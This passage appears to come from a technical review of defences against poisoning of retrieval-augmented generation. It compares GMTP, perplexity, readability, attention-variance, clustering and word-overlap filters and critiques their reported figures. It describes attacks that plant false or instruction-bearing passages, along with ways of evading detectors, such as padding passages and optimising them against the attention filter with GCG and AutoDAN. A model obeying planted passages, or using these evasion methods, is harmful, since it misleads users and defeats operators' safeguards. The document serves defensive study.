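GMTP keeps up to ten tokens with above-average $g_t$. It hides each one and has BERT, a masked language model, estimate the probability of the original token. The passage's score is the average of the five lowest probabilities. GMTP removes the passage if this score is below one tenth of the average score for 1,000 clean passages. This threshold is about 0.0225 on Natural Questions with DPR as the retriever.

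GMTP's token selection avoids averaging over clean prose. In the PoisonedRAG passages for that collection, 86% of the tokens GMTP selected were optimised. At that rate, eight or nine of the ten tokens selected from a 200-token passage would be optimised, and the five lowest probabilities would almost certainly all belong to them. Adding 800 tokens of clean prose would change the score only if some of those tokens influenced the similarity more than the optimised ones did.

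Kim and colleagues compared GMTP with a whole-text GPT-2 perplexity filter. The table gives the share of retrieved poisoned passages that each removed:

| Attack and retriever | Filter | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Contriever | Perplexity | 99.8% | 100% | 99.9% |
| | GMTP | 99.0% | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| Adversarial decoding, Contriever | Perplexity | 86.7% | 66.5% | 2.1% |
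| | GMTP | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Adversarial decoding, DPR | Perplexity | 54.8% | 61.7% | 21.0% |
| | GMTP | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Whole-text perplexity did just as well as GMTP against PoisonedRAG. This contrasts sharply with Zou and colleagues' own test, but the two tests used different poisoned passages. Kim and colleagues began each passage with 30 blank tokens and optimised them all, while the original attack starts from the question. The example Kim and colleagues published opens with "dade approved sweaters none cheerleading", which should score high on any perplexity filter.

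GMTP's advantage is against the more fluent attack, *Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2024), which has a language model propose each next token and keeps the candidates that are both readable and similar to the target questions. Kim and colleagues used it to write documents that make the system refuse questions containing the word "iPhone". They made only five documents for each trigger word, so the 100% figures come from very few texts, retrieved many times.

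The perplexity filter also used a lenient threshold of 200. A threshold of 50 would flag just under 5% of Qian's clean Natural Questions passages, close to GMTP's false positive rate of 4% to 5%, and might catch many more of the fluent documents.

GMTP's false positives may harm retrieval more than that rate suggests. Kim and colleagues measured nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant passages rank near the top. On MS MARCO with Contriever and no attack, GMTP lowered the score from 0.515 to 0.386, while the perplexity filter lowered it only to 0.505. If each question had one relevant passage, removing 5% of clean passages at random should reduce the score by about 5%, but GMTP reduced it by 25%. Either GMTP removes relevant passages much more often than other clean ones, or the 5% and 25% figures come from different settings.

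Kim and colleagues also tried optimising a single token per passage. GMTP still removed 50% to 70% of the retrieved passages, which they take as evidence that it can detect even one unnatural token. But one improbable token isn't enough for GMTP to remove a passage. Five token probabilities must average less than 0.0225, so none of them can exceed 0.1125, and the other four tokens must have been improbable too. Those four may have been names or rare words in the false statement, which a true statement could also contain.

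The GMTP paper does not test passages with no optimised tokens, and it says the method is likely to struggle with them. The fully fluent version of PoisonedRAG produces such passages. Their most influential words probably come from the question at the front, and BERT may predict many of those words easily.

### Asking a language model whether the text is readable

The beam-search attack BEAST produces nonsense with low perplexity, because it chooses among tokens that a language model rates as likely without checking whether the whole text is coherent. *Adversarial Decoding* proposes a simple filter for such text, in which the defender asks GPT-4o to score a text's readability from 0 to 5.

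The researchers compared this with a perplexity filter that used Llama-2-7B. They set each threshold to catch 80% of the adversarial texts, then measured how many legitimate texts the filter flagged:

| Purpose of the text | How the attacker made it | False positives, perplexity | False positives, readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG poisoning | BEAST | 13.3% | 0% |
| RAG poisoning | Adversarial decoding | 16.7% | 63.3% |
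| Jailbreaking | BEAST | 99.0% | 5.0% |
| Jailbreaking | Adversarial decoding | 99.0% | 25.0% |

The readability filter did much better against BEAST. The percentages for RAG poisoning are consistent with a sample of 30 legitimate documents. If that was the sample size, the observed false positive rate of 0% would be compatible with an actual rate of up to about 10%.

Adversarial decoding defeats the readability filter in the RAG test because its search directly rewards readability. The attacker doesn't need access to the defender's model. The search used readability scores from Llama-3.1-8B, and the finished texts still got past GPT-4o. Generating each text takes less than two minutes on a single GPU.

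Against the RAG attack in *Adversarial Decoding*, the perplexity filter's false positive rate was about a quarter of the readability filter's, although the paper describes the perplexity filter's rate as always high. The perplexity filter caught 80% of the poisoned documents while flagging 16.7% of the clean ones, so most of the poisoned documents, though readable, must have had higher perplexity than about five sixths of the MS MARCO texts. With a 16.7% false positive rate, a system that retrieves five clean passages per question would still lose almost one of them on average.

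The test didn't include a passage that makes a false claim in plain prose. Readability gives no basis for flagging such a passage, because it is as readable as a true one.

### Unusual attention to one passage

Perplexity and readability filters score each passage separately and don't measure its effect on the answer. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, look for that effect in attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it produces a new one. They argue that if one poisoned passage among ten changes the answer, it must have influenced the model more than the other nine did.

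Let $A_{ij}$ be the attention from token $i$ of the answer to token $j$ of the input, averaged over all the model's layers and attention heads. Each passage $z$ gets the score

$$\mathrm{Score}(z)=\sum_i\;\sum_{j\in\mathrm{Top}_\alpha(z)}A_{ij},$$

where $\mathrm{Top}_\alpha(z)$ is the set of its $\alpha$ most attended tokens. They tried values of 5 and 10, and also summed over every token. With a fixed $\alpha$, a passage can't change its score simply by being longer. The normalised score divides each passage's score by the total for all the passages and expresses it as a percentage, so the average for ten passages is 10%.

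The attention-variance filter computes the variance of these percentages. If the variance is above 26.2, the filter removes the passage with the highest score and repeats the calculation, up to a preset number of removals. The threshold is the mean plus one standard deviation of the variances for clean sets of passages from RealtimeQA, a collection of questions about recent news.

Suppose one passage gets 28% of the attention and the other nine get 8% each. The variance is

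$$\frac{18^2+9\times 2^2}{10}=36,$$

so the filter removes the first passage. If the other nine have equal shares, a passage needs about 25% of the attention to exceed the threshold.

An attention-based filter can catch fluent poison. Without the filter, one planted instruction among ten passages made Llama-2 give the attacker's answer to 88.2% of RealtimeQA questions. With it, the rate fell to between 1.6% and 5.0%, depending on $\alpha$. In successful PoisonedRAG attacks on Natural Questions, the filter removed the poisoned passage 64% to 71% of the time. Choudhary and colleagues left perplexity out of their comparison because they considered it a weaker defence, so there is no direct measurement of how much attention adds to perplexity.

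On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded on only 5% to 9% of questions without any defence when one of ten passages was poisoned, so there was little for the filter to prevent. For Llama-2, the filter reduced the share of correct answers under attack from 56.8% to about 50–52%. It also lowered accuracy on clean questions by about five or six percentage points on average. A passage that contains the right answer may receive the most attention, in which case the filter would remove good evidence.

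Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that this problem occurs when few passages contain the correct answer. They also note that the filter fails if most of the retrieved passages are poisoned, because the attention is then spread among them. PoisonedRAG's original setting is an extreme case, since all of the top five passages can be poisoned. In their main tests, Choudhary and colleagues also set the filter to remove at most one passage, which matched the number the attacker had planted, though an operator wouldn't know that number.

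#### The authors' own attacks on the filter

Choudhary and colleagues then designed attacks to hide the attention signal. They started from PoisonedRAG passages and used two jailbreak methods, GCG and AutoDAN, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_1+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_2.$$

$\mathcal{L}_1$ is low when the model is likely to give the attacker's answer, and $\mathcal{L}_2$ is the variance that the filter checks. The attacker needs the model, the question and every other retrieved passage.

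These attacks succeeded on 22% of questions on average and on 35% in the best cases. Each rate comes from 20 questions, so 35% is 7 of 20 and the true rate could be from about 15% to 59%. The researchers also favoured questions on which ordinary attacks had already worked, so the rates are higher than they would be on random questions. Each question took an average of 1.7 to 5.2 hours of computing, depending on the setting.

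In the version presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Choudhary and colleagues conclude that effective attacks that need little compute remain detectable. Their tests support this for the attacks available at the time. They leave to future work a proof that no attack can be both effective and hidden, and an optimiser that needs less compute could weaken the part of their argument that relies on compute requirements.

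A related detector flags answers for which the model's attention concentrates on a few documents. *When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also found that answers based on poisoned documents often have lower perplexity than normal ones, so checking the answer's perplexity doesn't help either. Kumar and Sahaym point out that the poisoned documents in the attention detector's test had 119 to 162 words, while every clean one had 100. Ranking the documents by word count alone gave an AUC of 0.999, so the test can't show how much attention contributes to detection.

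### Clustering and word overlap

Attackers often plant several passages for the same question, and these tend to resemble each other. *TrustRAG* (2025) uses this similarity in its first stage, which sorts the retrieved passages' embeddings into two clusters and looks for a suspiciously dense one. It also compares the wording of passages within a cluster, to avoid deleting clean text when only one passage is poisoned. In a second stage, the language model compares the remaining passages with information from its training.

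Clustering can catch fluent passages that perplexity misses, but it can also flag clean passages, because those about the same subject resemble each other. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, the first stage flagged 24.4% of clean passages, while a GPT-2 perplexity filter flagged 0.3%. Padding poisoned medical passages with shuffled words raised the first stage's miss rate from zero to 82.7%, but the perplexity filter caught all of those.

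The full system can also lower accuracy. Kim and colleagues tested TrustRAG on Natural Questions with Llama-2. It reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 80% to 11.5%, but correct answers to clean questions fell from 59.5% to 36%. With GMTP, the attack success rate was 3.5% and clean accuracy was 56.5%, although the poisoned passages had heavily optimised openings, which suit GMTP.

FilterRAG looks for passages that closely match both the question and its supposed answer. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give a small language model the question and one passage, and have it write an answer. They then compute

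$$\text{Freq-Density}=\frac{\text{occurrences of words shared with the question or answer}}{\text{number of different words in the passage}}.$$

Words with similar meanings also count as shared. If a poisoned passage has 30 different words and the shared ones occur 12 times, its density is 0.4. The filter removes passages whose density reaches a threshold.

A fluent PoisonedRAG passage should score high because it repeats the question and states its answer within a few dozen words, but a short, direct and true answer should score high too. The score is also vulnerable to another form of dilution, since adding 60 new, unrelated words to the example lowers its density to 0.13. Kumar and Sahaym list FilterRAG among the defences published without a false positive rate.

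Edemacu and colleagues also trained a classifier that combines this density with perplexity and two other features. The operator needs labelled examples of poisoned passages to train it.

### An independent benchmark

Most of these results come from the people who designed the defence. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks and seven defences, which had not all been designed for the same data. They found that detection-based defences had a negligible effect on most attacks. Systems that combined detection with changes to the prompt did better, but stopped only some of the attacks.

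Adding more correct information to the corpus had a much larger effect. The researchers made two expanded versions of each collection by adding texts that support the right answers to the target questions. These are the shares of questions for which the attacker got the intended answer:

| Collection and attack | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, fluent PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
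| Natural Questions, CRAG-AS | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| Natural Questions, CRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| MS MARCO, fluent PoisonedRAG | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| MS MARCO, CRAG-AS | 76% | 7% | 2% |
| MS MARCO, CRAG-AK | 96% | 66% | 44% |

CRAG-AS and CRAG-AK are two versions of CorruptRAG, an attack that presents its false claim as a correction of outdated information. According to the paper's text, CRAG-AS stays highly effective on the expanded collections, but the paper's table shows this for CRAG-AK instead.

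An operator can add clean texts to the corpus to compete with the poisoned ones for places in the top results. This protects well-documented facts, which many pages repeat, but does little for a question that only one document in the corpus can answer. It is also hard to add texts for the target questions without knowing which questions the attacker chose.

### What chunking and reranking already stop

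Cutting documents into chunks can separate the text that gets a passage retrieved from the text that changes the answer. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* measures the effect on retrieval by dividing the similarity score of a document's best chunk by the whole document's score. With a chunk size of 128, the median ratio was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG and 0.30 for Joint-GCG. The paper estimates that a chunk needs a ratio of about 0.70 to survive reranking by a second model.

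These figures probably don't apply to ordinary PoisonedRAG passages, because most of them fit whole in a 128-token chunk and keep their full score. The test may have used longer documents or measured chunks in characters. An attacker can also plan for chunking by making each part of the document self-contained. The same paper introduces such an attack, which had a median of 0.81 at the same chunk size.

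Reranking gives a smaller reduction in Qian's tests. A small reranker cut the share of poisoned passages in the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2% and the attacker's success rate by 10.7 percentage points. Two larger rerankers cut the share of poisoned passages to 68.9% and 68.4%. Qian estimates that reranking adds 100 to 200 milliseconds per question.

*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, another ICML 2026 paper, found that reranking strongly reduced the effect of earlier attacks. Its own attack makes small changes to readable false documents so that they rank well with the reranker too, and a single document can still be enough. The reranker could also serve as a detector. In *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals*, Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues (2026) look for signs of poisoning in the reranker's internal activations and report catching over 85% of cases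 at a very low false positive rate.

### Computing cost and access

The methods differ in what the operator must have access to:

| Method | Input and access needed | Main extra computation per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | The text and a scoring model | One pass through the scoring model |
| GMTP | The question and the retriever's weights | Retriever gradients and up to ten BERT predictions |
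| Readability | The text and a capable language model | One request to that model |
| Attention | The question, all retrieved passages and an open model's attention weights | A share of at least one generated answer |
| TrustRAG, first stage | The retrieved passages and their embeddings | Clustering and comparison of wording |
| FilterRAG | The question and a small language model | One generated answer |

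GMTP needs the retriever's gradients, so it won't work with a retriever available only through an API that returns embeddings. Attention filtering needs attention weights, but these can come from a different model than the one that answers the question. Choudhary and colleagues used Mistral-7B to filter passages for GPT-4o, whose attention weights are not public. On multiple-choice questions with planted instructions, this reduced the attack's success rate from 19.6% to about 5%.

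Published timings come from different hardware. Kim and colleagues found GMTP about 20% faster than GPT-2 perplexity on graphics processors. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, TrustRAG's first stage took 125 milliseconds per question, compared with about half a second for GPT-2 perplexity. A method that checks whether passages contradict each other took 7.3 seconds and flagged 42% of clean passages.

Perplexity and readability are the only methods in the table that work on a single document as it enters the corpus. At Kumar and Sahaym's speed, scoring all 2.68 million Natural Questions passages with GPT-2 would take about 37 hours. A readability check would need 2.68 million requests to a much larger model.
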